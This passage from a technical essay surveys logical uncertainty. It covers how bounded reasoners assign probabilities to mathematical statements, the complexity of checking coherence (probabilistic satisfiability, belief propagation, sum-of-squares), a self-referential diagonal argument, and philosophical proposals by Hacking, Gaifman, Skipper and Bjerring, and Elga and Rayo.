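Other models depart less from the standard theory. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that David Ahn and Haluk Ergin treat a description as a way of dividing a given set of states. This can explain why people react to how finely an event is divided into cases, but it cannot represent doubt about whether N is prime, because N is prime either in every consistent state or in none.

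Adam Bjorndahl and Halpern's one-step model, in *Language-based Decisions* (2021), allows the actions themselves to be vague. An action might be "if it rains, make sure the audience stays dry", which leaves open whether to hire a tent or move indoors. Bjorndahl and Halpern's *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) extends the model to sequences of actions. Their theorem constructs states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities, along with a "selection function" for how the agent fills in what a description leaves out. An agent that chooses between descriptions may thus be unsure what its own options involve, as well as what follows from them.

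### What each axiom buys

The model closest to Christiano's procedure is in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, by the economists Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020). Its agent ranks bets that yield one unit of utility if a sentence is true and nothing otherwise, as well as lotteries over such bets.

They begin with two weak requirements. The agent must understand that a bet on a trivially true sentence always pays and a bet on a trivially false sentence never does, and its preferences between lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For example, if it values a bet on a sentence at 1/2 and a bet on the sentence's negation at 1/4, it must value an even chance of getting one or the other at 3/8. These requirements still allow it to value a bet on "the sentence or its negation" at 1, or at any other number from 0 to 1.

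Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that any agent meeting these requirements can be represented by an ordinary probability distribution over some set of states, however inconsistent the agent's numbers are. So the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can hold for bets on mathematics, contrary to Dai's worry, but they do little to help Christiano. The construction in effect gives each sentence its own set of states, so the value of one bet doesn't constrain the value of another. Each further axiom in the table adds some of the missing constraints and implies the axioms above it.

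| Axiom | What the agent must do | What this buys |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Value bets on logically equivalent sentences equally | Equivalent sentences are true in the same states |
| Implication | If A implies B, value a bet on B at least as highly as one on A | B is true in every state where A is true |
| Inclusion–exclusion | If A and B each imply C, value C at no less than A plus B minus "A and B" (and likewise for longer lists) | "A and B" is true in exactly the states where both A and B are |
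| Additivity | If A and B cannot both be true, value "A or B" at the sum of the two | The states obey classical logic, and the probabilities are coherent |

An observer who finds that an agent violates one of these axioms often cannot tell what kind of mistake it is making. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of subjects thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose a subject gives these descriptions probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin can represent the subject's bets with a proper probability distribution that includes a state where Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller. They can represent the same bets equally well by keeping every state logically consistent and dropping the rule that a set of states is at least as probable as any set inside it.

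Some apparent mistakes in logic are differences in background assumptions. Someone who would rather bet that water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may be thinking in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius. If an agent satisfies Implication for pure logic, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin can identify the largest part of an observer's background theory that the agent's bets respect. In that sense, an agent could make no mistakes in logic and still be ignorant of some arithmetic.

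A limited reasoner cannot meet even that standard in general, because it cannot guarantee Equivalence, the weakest axiom in the table. A truth table that checks whether two formulas are equivalent doubles in length with each added variable, and no program can decide, for every pair of sentences, whether the axioms of arithmetic imply that they are equivalent. Without Equivalence, the value of a bet may depend on its wording. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo accept something similar in their fragmented decision theory, where the information an agent can use depends on the task it faces. But Piermont and Zuazo-Garin need Equivalence to extend their model from bets on one sentence to acts that pay different amounts on several sentences. Most decisions involve acts like these, so an agent that gives up Equivalence needs another way to combine its answers.

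## What distribution a set of answers implies

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if two programs both print 1, and a limited reasoner gives probability 0.8 that the first prints 1 and 0.3 that the second does. If the outputs are independent, the ticket is worth 24. But the two answers alone allow any value from 10 to 30. To settle on a value, the agent needs probabilities for the possible pairs of outputs, and the reasoner has given probabilities only for each program separately. This is the practical side of Christiano's 2011 question about how his algorithm would have to represent a distribution that is only implicit in its answers.

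A limited reasoner's answers may not imply any probability distribution. They form what MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, calls a "plausibility function", whose values need not be consistent with one another.

### When a distribution fits the answers

A set of *n* basic statements, such as "the first program prints 1", has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. A distribution gives each combination a probability of 0 or more, and these probabilities add up to 1. It fits an answer about a statement if the probabilities of the combinations that make the statement true add up to that answer. An implicit distribution is one that fits all the answers. Nils Nilsson proposed this test in 1986, and Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou write it in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) as a system of linear equations, with one equation for each answer and one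 unknown for each combination.

In Nilsson's example, A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.3. Can "A implies B" have probability 0.6? The implication is false only when A is true and B is false. Since B is true with probability 0.3, at least 0.5 of A's probability falls on cases where B is false, so the implication can have at most 0.5. No distribution fits an answer of 0.6. If the answer were 0.4, exactly one distribution would fit:

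| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If A and B are the statements about the two programs, the ticket is then worth 20. So a set of answers may imply many distributions, one, or none.

The test is weaker than full coherence because it covers only words like "and", "or" and "not". The earlier answers of 0.7 for "N is prime" and 0.5 for "N has a divisor other than 1 and itself" pass it unless the reasoner also gives probability 1 to "exactly one of these is true".

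### Tables and procedures

The most direct way to store a distribution is a table with one entry per combination. Fifty statements require about a quadrillion entries, and three hundred require more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

However, most of the entries can be zero. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any distribution fits *m* answers, then one with at most *m* + 1 non-zero entries also fits them. Fifty answers would therefore need at most 51 combinations, which are easy to store but hard to find among the quadrillion.

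A reasoner can also store a procedure for computing any entry instead of the table itself. A belief network, or Bayesian network, puts the variables in order and gives each one a small table of its probabilities given the few earlier variables that directly influence it. The probability of a whole combination is the product of the matching entries, one from each small table. With fifty yes-or-no variables and at most three direct influences on each, the small tables hold at most 400 numbers. A program can draw a random combination from the network by going through the variables in order and choosing each value at random with the probability given in its table.

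Huggins (2013) points out in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that drawing samples can be much easier than computing probabilities. A program could toss fifty fair coins and feed the results into a complicated logical formula. A single run takes an instant, and 10,000 runs will usually estimate the probability that the formula is true to within 0.01. The exact probability is the number of combinations that make the formula true, divided by 2⁵⁰, and there may be no quick way to count them.

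If a reasoner computes every answer exactly from one table or one network, the answers fit a distribution. A reasoner short of time often takes a different shortcut for each question, and then its answers may not fit any distribution.

### Three answers that cannot fit together

Three programs each print 0 or 1. Let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third program prints 1. A reasoner gives each statement probability 1/2 and is certain, for each pair of statements, that exactly one of the two is true.

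Any two of the statements have a valid table. For A and B, "A true, B false" gets 1/2, "A false, B true" gets 1/2, and the other two combinations get 0. The three tables also agree wherever they overlap. For example, both tables that include A give it probability 1/2.

No distribution over all three statements fits these tables. In two of the eight combinations, all three statements are true or all three are false, so no pair differs. In each of the other six, one statement differs in truth value from the other two, so exactly two pairs differ. The average number of differing pairs is therefore at most 2 under any distribution, but the reasoner's answers imply an average of 3. To reach 3, the six mixed combinations would need a total probability of 3/2, which would leave −1/2 for the other two.

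Any two of the tables would have been harmless. If the reasoner had left out the question about A and C, its answers would fit a distribution that gives 1/2 to "true, false, true" and 1/2 to "false, true, false". The general recipe for joining two tables that overlap in B is

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

The third table closes a loop, and it may contradict what the first two imply about A and C. *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1962) identifies exactly which arrangements of overlapping tables extend to a joint distribution whenever the tables agree on their overlaps. If each table covers two statements, the arrangement must contain no loops.

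Such answers need not come from carelessness. A reasoner that is certain of every simple rule of a problem with a single solution, but unsure of the solution, must give answers that no distribution fits. Suppose someone has not yet solved a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution. She is certain of the rules and the printed digits, and she gives probability 1/2 to a particular cell containing a 4. Every way of filling the grid except the solution breaks some rule, so putting any probability on it would lower that rule's probability below 1. A distribution that fits her certainties must therefore put all its probability on the solution, which gives the cell a probability of 0 or 1 of containing a 4. Windows on Theory's *A different type of pseudo* (2015), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, makes this argument about logical formulas with a single solution.

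### Message passing

Belief propagation, the best-known message-passing method, produces the answers about the three programs. It uses a network whose links between variables stand for rules or influences, and it computes a message in each direction along every link. The message from A to B contains a plausibility score for each value of B, based on the rule on the link and the messages reaching A along its other links. Belief propagation recomputes the messages until they stop changing, then combines them into marginals, which are probability tables for single variables and for linked pairs.

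The marginals are exact when the network has no loops. A message on a loop can return to where it started, so the program may count the same evidence more than once.

Now suppose that A, B and C are linked in a triangle, that linked statements must differ, and that the initial messages favour true and false equally. The rule only swaps true and false, so the messages never change and the method stops immediately. It returns 1/2 for each statement and, for each pair, a table in which the two statements certainly differ. Computer scientists call such marginals locally consistent, because each pair's table agrees with the answers for its two statements. The marginals are locally consistent here even though the three rules cannot all hold.

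The same thing happens in much larger problems. In a random 3SAT formula, each clause specifies a value, true or false, for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. When there are many variables, such formulas almost always have a solution below about 4.267 clauses per variable and almost never above it. According to Windows on Theory, belief propagation correctly predicts the entropy of the set of solutions, a measure of how many there are, up to about 3.86 clauses per variable. Beyond that its predictions are wrong, and it predicts that solutions exist up to 4.667, so between 4.267 and 4.667 its answers describe solutions of formulas that almost always have none.

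### Pseudo-distributions

*Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) surveys the sum-of-squares method, which tests answers more strictly. The method works with averages of polynomials. Let *a* be 1 if A is true and −1 if A is false, and define *b* and *c* the same way for B and C. The product *ab* is 1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ, so if they differ with probability *p*, the average of *ab* is 1 − 2*p*.

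A pseudo-expectation of degree *d* assigns an "average" Ẽ(*P*) to every polynomial *P* of degree at most *d*, under three conditions:

- Ẽ(1) = 1.
- Ẽ is linear, so the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and multiplying a polynomial by a constant multiplies its average by the same constant.
- Ẽ(*P*²) is never negative, for any *P* of degree at most *d*/2.

The averages of a real distribution meet all three conditions, because squares are never negative. But other assignments of averages meet them too. These come from pseudo-distributions, which resemble distributions but may give some combinations negative probabilities, provided that no square of low degree has a negative average.

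The reasoner's answers about the three programs fail at degree 2. Since *a*², *b*² and *c*² are all 1,

(*a* + *b* + *c*)² = 3 + 2(*ab* + *ac* + *bc*)

If every pair certainly differs, the three products each average −1, and the square averages 3 − 6 = −3.

Suppose instead that the reasoner had said each pair differs with probability 3/4. The products then average −1/2 and the square (*a* + *b* + *c*)² averages 0, which is allowed, as are the averages of the other squares at this degree. But no distribution fits, because the three probabilities add up to 2.25 and the limit is 2. The problem appears at degree 4. Let *t* = 1 + *ab* + *ac* + *bc*. Then *t*² = 4*t*, which would average 4 × (1 − 3/2) = −2, and a square cannot have a negative average.

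Raising the degree detects more contradictions but takes longer. With *n* variables, the running time grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to the degree. Degree 2*n* is enough to detect any contradiction among true-or-false statements, but at that degree the work is comparable to checking all 2ⁿ combinations of truth values.

Barak and Steurer also connect these tests to proofs. For a system of polynomial equations whose solutions all lie within a known bound, either a sum-of-squares proof of degree *d* shows that the system has no solution, or a pseudo-distribution of degree *d* satisfies it, but never both. So no sum-of-squares proof of degree *d* can reveal a contradiction in answers from such a pseudo-distribution. That is an attractive standard for a reasoner with a fixed amount of computation, though the answers cover only questions of low degree, and whether ten particular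 statements are all true is a question of degree 10.

Answers can pass the tests without describing anything real. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, discusses a graph of *n* points that supposedly hides a clique, a set of *k* points with a link between every two. An observer with little time, asked how likely point 17 is to belong to the clique, might start from *k*/*n*, raise the number if point 17 has unusually many links, and give probability 0 to two unlinked points both being members. If there is no such clique, the observer cannot tell and will give the same kind of answers. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

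*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) proves that the sum-of-squares method behaves like this observer. In a large random graph where each pair of points is linked with probability 1/2, the biggest clique almost certainly has only about 2 log₂ *n* points. Yet for any fixed degree, a pseudo-distribution almost certainly exists over cliques of nearly √*n* points. The theorem concerns very large graphs, but when *n* is a million, the two numbers are about 40 and 1,000. The paper constructs the pseudo-distribution by requiring the estimates for random graphs to match, on average, the true values for graphs in which someone has planted a clique.

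### The cost of computing a probability

A reasoner could try to avoid all this by keeping a belief network and computing every answer from it. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A fast method for computing any conditional probability in any network would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists believe such a method exists. ("Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which here is the total size of the network's tables.) Huggins explains that inference is this hard because a network can encode any logical formula, so a general inference method could decide whether the formula has a solution.

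The exact probability of a formula is a count of its solutions, and counting can be hard even when deduction is easy. Roth (1993) proved this in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* for two simple kinds of formula. Horn formulas consist of rules like "if these statements are true, so is that one", and checking whether one has a solution takes time proportional to its length. Monotone formulas contain no negations, so making every variable true satisfies them. Counting the solutions is intractable for both kinds, and even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted cases Roth studied. An agent that replaces its theorem prover with exact probabilities may therefore face a harder problem.

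Approximation does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a conditional probability in an arbitrary network, either to within a fixed distance or to within a fixed factor. Random sampling does not help either, unless NP problems have fast randomised solutions, which complexity theorists also doubt. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* gives the fixed-distance result for any error below 0.5. A program that answers 0.5 to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5, so no fast procedure can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

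Conditioning on evidence is the difficult part. Sampling the fifty coins gave a good estimate of how often the formula is true. To estimate how often the first coin lands heads *given* that the formula is true, the program has to discard every run in which the formula is false. If only one combination in a quadrillion satisfies the formula, 10,000 runs will almost certainly include none that the program can use.

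Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that approximate inference in a Bayesian network is NP-hard even with a single piece of evidence, if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also give a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme values. The algorithm is useful for a medical network in which symptoms are only loosely tied to diseases, but less useful for mathematics, where one fact often completely determines another. For example, the sum of a number's digits determines whether 3 divides it.

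### The cost of checking the answers

Suppose the reasoner answers however it can and checks afterwards whether some distribution fits. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so it is NP-hard, but a correct "yes" has a short proof, which is a list of at most *m* + 1 combinations with their probabilities. The problem stays NP-complete even when every question concerns one statement or two joined by "or", with negations allowed. Without probabilities, a program can quickly decide whether a set of such statements can all be true.

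The proof uses graph colouring, which can be pictured as scheduling exams in three time slots so that courses sharing a student get different slots. For every course, the reasoner gives each slot probability 1/3. It is certain that no course occupies two slots and that no two courses with a shared student have the same slot. If a valid timetable exists, rotating the slots produces two more, and giving each of these three timetables probability 1/3 fits all the answers. If there is no valid timetable, no distribution fits. Checking whether some distribution fits the answers is therefore as hard as finding out whether a valid timetable exists. The three programs are a small version of the same problem, with three courses, two slots and a shared student for each pair of courses.

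The problem is still NP-complete if some of the answers are conditional probabilities. It becomes easy if each question involves at most two statements and the links between statements form no loops.

When no distribution fits the answers, someone who bets according to them can always be offered a set of bets that is certain to lose. But confirming that a given set of bets always loses requires finding the combination in which it does best, and that problem is also NP-complete, even with two statements per question.

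These results concern methods that must handle every case, and many actual sets of answers will be easier to check. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) presents an algorithm for a broader version of the consistency problem and tests how the difficulty varies between instances. No program can carry out the check in general for statements of arithmetic, where the relevant connections include everything the axioms imply.

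A reasoner can also make the check unnecessary by storing a list of a thousand combinations and answering every question with the share of the list in which the statement is true. Its answers would always fit a distribution, namely the list. But the combinations would have to obey all the rules the reasoner accepts, and finding even one that does can be as hard as the original problem. In the Sudoku example, it means solving the puzzle. The reasoner could allow combinations that break a few rules, and its answers would still fit together, but it would no longer be certain of rules that it can plainly see are true. If it stays certain of the rules and estimates the rest, it usually can't quickly check whether its answers contradict one another.

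## Why the answers cannot be fully consistent, and what to ask for instead

Any procedure that always returns a probability for questions of arithmetic breaks the laws of probability somewhere, whatever method it follows and however much computation it uses. A limited reasoner would therefore still be incoherent even if it could find contradictions quickly. Its designers need a weaker standard than full coherence, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several since the 1960s.

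### A program that does the opposite

The proof needs only a short program that asks the reasoner about itself:

```
def contrary():
    p = answer("contrary() returns 1")
    if p < 0.5:
        return 1
    return 0
```

A standard construction in the theory of computation lets a program contain a full description of its own code, so its question here is well defined.

If the reasoner answers 0.3, contrary() returns 1. Each step of the run is simple arithmetic, so the axioms of arithmetic prove this result. A coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 also gives probability 1 to everything they prove, so the coherent probability here is 1. If the reasoner answers 0.8, contrary() returns 0. The axioms then prove that it does not return 1, so the coherent probability is 0. Any answer the reasoner gives differs from the coherent probability by at least 0.5.

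The only assumption about the reasoner is that it always answers. The axioms must be consistent, since no coherent assignment can be certain of inconsistent ones. They must also be strong enough to prove the result of every program that halts, and a few basic facts about addition and multiplication are enough for that. No program can compute a coherent assignment that is certain of such axioms, or even approximate one to any desired accuracy. The coherent probability would have to be 0 or 1, so contrary() could compute an approximation to within 0.1 and still do the opposite.

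The reasoner fails because it uses up its fixed budget before it can compute the result of contrary(), which runs the reasoner and then does a little more work. A reasoner with twice the budget could answer this question correctly, but it would fail on a version of contrary() that calls the larger reasoner. A program can do better if it may revise its answers forever, as in logical induction.

### Coherence leaves no doubt about computations

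If someone could give the agent a coherent assignment of probabilities, the agent would be logically omniscient. It could then have no doubt about the output of any program that halts, including whether another player's program cooperates.

A coherent assignment can be uncertain only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the statement that the axioms are consistent. It must assign 0 or 1 to any statement that calculation would settle, but a limited reasoner is mostly uncertain about statements of this kind. So if the reasoner answers 0.7 for "N is prime", that answer alone conflicts with the axioms, even if it is consistent with all the reasoner's other answers.

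### Why it is not enough to require the obvious

A compromise that requires the reasoner to get only the easy logic right fails, and a bet from *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) shows why. Professor Moriarty offers John Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if the following sentence, M, is true. S stands for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy".

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

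M can never be true. The part before the main "and" requires sun, the last part requires wind, and the part between them rules out having both. "Not M" is therefore a theorem, but Watson has not yet proved it. He would buy the ticket if he gave M a probability above 0.05.

The easy part of logic seems to include rules such as giving "it is sunny" at least as much probability as "it is sunny and windy". Suppose Watson must follow every rule of this kind, so that his probability never falls when he moves from a statement to an obvious consequence of it. A proof is a chain of such moves. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then

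P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)

and Watson must give Aₙ at least as much probability as A₁, even if nobody could see the connection at a glance. One such chain leads from M to "it is windy and not windy", which obviously has probability 0. M must then have probability 0 as well, so a rule about obvious steps has made Watson omniscient.

Impossible worlds, which Lipman used to describe an agent's mistakes, do not avoid the problem. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, consider a world in which A is true and B is false although A implies B. Such a world must break a trivial rule at some step in the proof from A to B, so requiring every world to obey the trivial rules excludes all worlds of this kind.

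Any weaker standard therefore has to break the chain somewhere.

### Learning by thought alone

The British statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, with no new observation. Computer chess was one of his main examples. A program's probability that White can force a win may rise or fall as the program examines more moves. Watson might likewise give M a probability of 0.3 at first and 0 after ten minutes with a pencil. The chain does no harm if he has not yet followed it to the end.

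Good's idea of dynamic probability allows for doubt about M but hardly limits how much. Watson could start at 0.3 or 0.9 without making a mistake by that standard.

Savage saw in 1967 that his own theory did not allow for such changes. If someone had to bet on a remote digit of pi, the theory would require him to know the digit even if computing it cost more than the bet was worth. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, frame Savage's challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They start from de Finetti's betting game, in which someone names a price at which he will either buy or sell a ticket. A ticket on M will certainly be worth nothing, so the only price that avoids a sure loss is zero.

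One existing reply to Savage relaxes the requirement that combinations of statements have probabilities whenever the statements themselves do. Another is Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds some information from the statistician. Suppose the Stooge told Watson only that Moriarty had written the sentence and that one in five of Moriarty's sentences are true. Watson could then give the sentence probability 0.2, just as he would for a ball drawn from an urn. But he would be ignoring the sentence's wording, which is evidence he could have used, so the device violates the principle that people should reason from their total evidence.

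The reasoner arrives at 0.7 for N in a similar way. It treats N as if it were drawn at random from the numbers that pass fifty trial divisions, although it can see every digit of N. A limited reasoner can hardly avoid leaving out evidence in this way, because it lacks the time to work out what all of its evidence implies.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors propose to accept incoherence and measure it. A rate of incoherence is a bettor's guaranteed loss relative to the size of the bets. If Watson will pay £30 for a £100 ticket on M, an opponent can sell it to him and be sure of keeping the £30, which is 30 per cent of the prize. If more thought brings his price down to £10, the rate falls to 10 per cent. The fall measures what he gains by thinking, but he can't calculate the rate until he knows that M is a contradiction.

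### Holding the reasoner to what it knows

In the same year as Savage's challenge, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested tying the laws of probability to knowledge. In his version, a statement must have probability 1 only if the person knows it is true, and the probability of "A or B" must equal the probability of A plus the probability of B only if the person knows that A and B cannot both be true. Watson does not know that M is false, so he may give it 0.3.

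Hacking placed no minimum on what a person must know, because he thought any such requirement would lead back towards omniscience. But having no minimum also excuses someone who gives "sunny and windy" a higher probability than "sunny". Hacking hoped that betting would still impose some discipline, since Watson would be at fault if he lost to a bookmaker who knows no more than he does, though not if he lost to a logically omniscient one. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied, as Skipper and Bjerring recount, that if Watson is unaware of a contradiction in his probabilities, a bookmaker with the same knowledge is unaware of it too, and so cannot exploit it. Watson then counts as rational however obvious the contradiction is.

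Dogramaci revives Hacking's proposal with two changes. The rules depend on what a person can know, so nobody can escape them by refusing to draw a conclusion. They also cover only statements that the person has considered or ought to consider. He takes this idea from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with useless consequences. Under one of the resulting rules, someone who has considered A and B and can know that A implies B must give B at least as much probability as A.

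In Dogramaci's sense, people can know what follows by a simple step, but not a remote consequence for which they have no proof. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Before anyone had proved it, a mathematician could reasonably be less sure of it than of the axioms of arithmetic. Some doubt was reasonable even after Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in public, since that version contained an error. Watson is in the same position with M. He need not adjust his probability for M to fit the intermediate steps until he considers them, but once he has worked through the proof he must lower it to 0.

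Dogramaci wants rules about reasoning as well as its results. If someone gives B less probability than A and can know that A is true only if B is, she must raise B's probability or lower A's *because of* that knowledge. Reaching the right numbers in some other way is not enough. He thinks such rules explain the rules about which probabilities fit together at a given moment.

Tying the rules to knowledge matters because a person's own sense of what is possible may be too permissive. The philosopher Robbie Williams proposes that a person's probabilities must obey laws based on what she thinks might be true, even if it is logically impossible. Dogramaci doubts that anyone could break those laws. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. If she thinks that it cannot both rain and snow, the last number should be 1. But an observer can always say that she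 must think both might happen, in which case she has made no mistake. The same worry applies to the representation theorems of Lipman and of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, which add impossible states until an agent's choices make sense.

Dogramaci's proposal relies on the freedom not to consider a question, which is its weak point when applied to a machine. Defenders of omniscience compare ideal rationality to ideal chess, but Dogramaci rejects the comparison because a chess player has to move, whereas a thinker is free to form no view. A limited reasoner is more like the chess player, since it must return a number for every question. When it has neither a proof nor a refutation, Dogramaci's rules let it return almost any number.

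### A few sentences or a few steps

Haim Gaifman, a logician at Columbia University, proposed in 2004 that a reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, judged by deductions that use only sentences in that set. If Watson's set contains M, S and W but none of the longer phrases in M, no deduction within the set proves "not M", so M can have probability 0.3. If Watson adds all the phrases, M must have probability 0. A reasoner can enforce coherence over a small enough set by storing a full table.

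The limit on deductions is essential. The philosopher Daniel Garber earlier restricted probabilities to the language of a particular problem, such as the terms a seventeenth-century physicist would use. He treated "theory A implies result B" as a simple statement that the physicist could be unsure of and later learn. But his language included every combination of its sentences using "and", "or" and "not", so, as Eells pointed out, even a small vocabulary yields extremely complicated logical truths, all of which must have probability 1. M uses only two simple sentences, so in Garber's system Watson would have to reject it at once.

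Gaifman's approach avoids this, but it makes the probability of M depend on which sentences are in the set. The designer must decide when to enlarge the set, and the reasoner can't judge from coherence within the old set how far to trust its probabilities once the set is enlarged.

Skipper and Bjerring limit the number of steps instead. In their definition, X *n*-entails Y if a reasoner can get from X to Y in at most *n* steps, each applying a rule from a chosen list. Suppose the only rule is to infer either part of an "and" statement. Then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B", which 1-entails A, but the first statement only 2-entails A. Because *n*-entailment does not carry over along a chain, the collapse into omniscience does not occur.

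They then place a condition only on the probabilities the reasoner can reach by thinking, not on its present ones. If A *n*-entails B and the reasoner gives A probability *x*, it can bring its probability for B to at least *x* within *n* steps of reasoning. Likewise, if it can prove a logical truth within *n* steps, it can become certain of that truth within *n* steps. With ordinary rules of logic, a proof of "not M" takes about a dozen steps. The theory therefore implies that Watson can become certain that M is false if he can manage twenty steps, but doesn't imply this if he can manage only five.

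In their model, the reasoner's probabilities are spread over worlds that can be as illogical as one likes. It reasons by adding to each world some statements that follow within *n* steps from those already true there, without changing the world's probability. Christiano's decision rule needs conditional probabilities, but dividing P(A and B) by P(B) can give the wrong result here, because A and B may both be true in an illogical world where "A and B" is not. They instead divide the total probability of the worlds where A and B are both true by that of the worlds where B is true. An agent that has only a limited reasoner's answers cannot do this, because it has no access to the worlds. It can ask about "A and B", but the answer is about that sentence and may not match the reasoner's answers about A and B.

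The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that the theory describes what a reasoner can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivialities, and that a formal theory need not say which conclusions are worth drawing, just as it need not say which evidence is worth collecting. That may be a reasonable limit for a philosophical theory, but the agent has to choose using the probabilities it has now, and this theory lets them violate even the simplest entailment until the agent has done the reasoning.

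### A different set of probabilities for each choice

In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Only seconds remain, but Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should plainly look at the note. But on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

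Watson could maximise expected utility with incoherent probabilities, but Elga and Rayo find that this leaves two questions open. The first is which description of an option to use. A pianist who presses a key with the ring finger of her left hand uses both "the second finger from the left" and "the fourth finger from the right", and incoherent probabilities may give the two descriptions different expected utilities. The second is how to describe new evidence, since learning "sunny and windy" could change an agent's other probabilities differently from learning "windy and sunny". A decision theory for incoherent agents would have to answer both questions, and Elga and Rayo do not say that this is impossible. The same kind of problem arose for the agent whose choice depended on whether it asked if N is prime or if N has a divisor.

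Elga and Rayo's own theory keeps the probabilities coherent but gives one person several sets of them. They introduce it with a crossword clue for an English word ending in MT. Many people who know and can spell "dreamt" fail to think of it. They can use this knowledge when writing an essay, or when asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not when trying to solve the clue. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by an "access table", which lists the conditions in which she might have to choose and gives a coherent probability function for each. In each condition she should take the action with the highest expected utility according to that condition's function. A person with the same probabilities in every condition is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

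Elga and Rayo let a coherent probability function give M a chance of being true by attaching probabilities to possible worlds, including worlds in which words such as "and" and "or" work differently. M is false in every world where these words have their usual meanings, but it could be true in a world where they do not. A person who understands the words must be certain that they work normally for the sentences she is attending to. If she has "sunny" and "windy" in mind, she must give "sunny and windy" no more probability than "sunny". But if she has only M as a whole in mind, she doesn't have to see how its parts fit together.

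The chain of obvious steps therefore breaks between conditions. A competent thinker respects each step when she is considering its sentences, but she need not consider the whole chain at once.

Thinking consists of moving through these conditions. Each time Watson attends to some part of M, he learns how "and", "or" and "not" apply to it, and he updates all his probability functions on this. Elga and Rayo prove that Watson can reasonably doubt M at first by means of a model in which the truth value of every sentence starts out like the toss of a fair coin. If Watson works through M from the outside in, the model gives these probabilities:

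| What Watson has taken in so far | Probability of M |
|---|---|
| M only as a whole | 1/2 |
| M joins two parts by "and" | 1/4 |
| The second part also joins two parts by "and" | 1/8 |
| The first part is "(S and not W) or S" | 3/16 |
| How "not" and "or" work in the second part | 9/32 |
| "S and W" and "W and S" depend on S and W | 1/8 |
| "S and not W" depends on S and "not W" | 0 |

The probability rises and falls along the way, and the contradiction appears only at the last step. Every earlier probability is above 0.05, so if Watson had to decide before then, he would buy the ticket. At 1/8, for example, he would expect to gain £12.50 − £5 = £7.50. Buying would maximise expected utility by his probabilities at the time, but he would lose £5.

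Watson can also keep thinking. Elga and Rayo treat attending to a particular phrase as an action like any other, which Watson should take if it has the highest expected utility by his current probabilities. If he thinks a phrase he has not yet examined is likely to be revealing, examining it can have higher expected utility than buying the ticket now. In their story, he keeps thinking, finds the contradiction and declines the bet. They acknowledge that this approach risks a regress, because working out whether to think further also takes thought.

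The theory's requirements are still hard for ordinary people to meet. Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo an example about a card from a shuffled pack. A poker player has in mind "it is an ace", with probability 4/52, and "it is a heart", with probability 13/52. She gives "ace and heart" 1/52. The theory requires her to give "ace or heart" exactly 16/52, although few people would call her irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of their simple model, and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to state concisely.

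One could also object that using worlds where "and" has a different meaning treats ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of language. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it, until a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that his system was inconsistent. His mistake seems to have been about collections rather than words. Elga and Rayo answer that a belief corresponds to a pattern across the whole access table, which predicts what a person will say and infer, rather than to a high probability in any one row. The dispute matters little for a limited reasoner, which only has to assign numbers to sentences.

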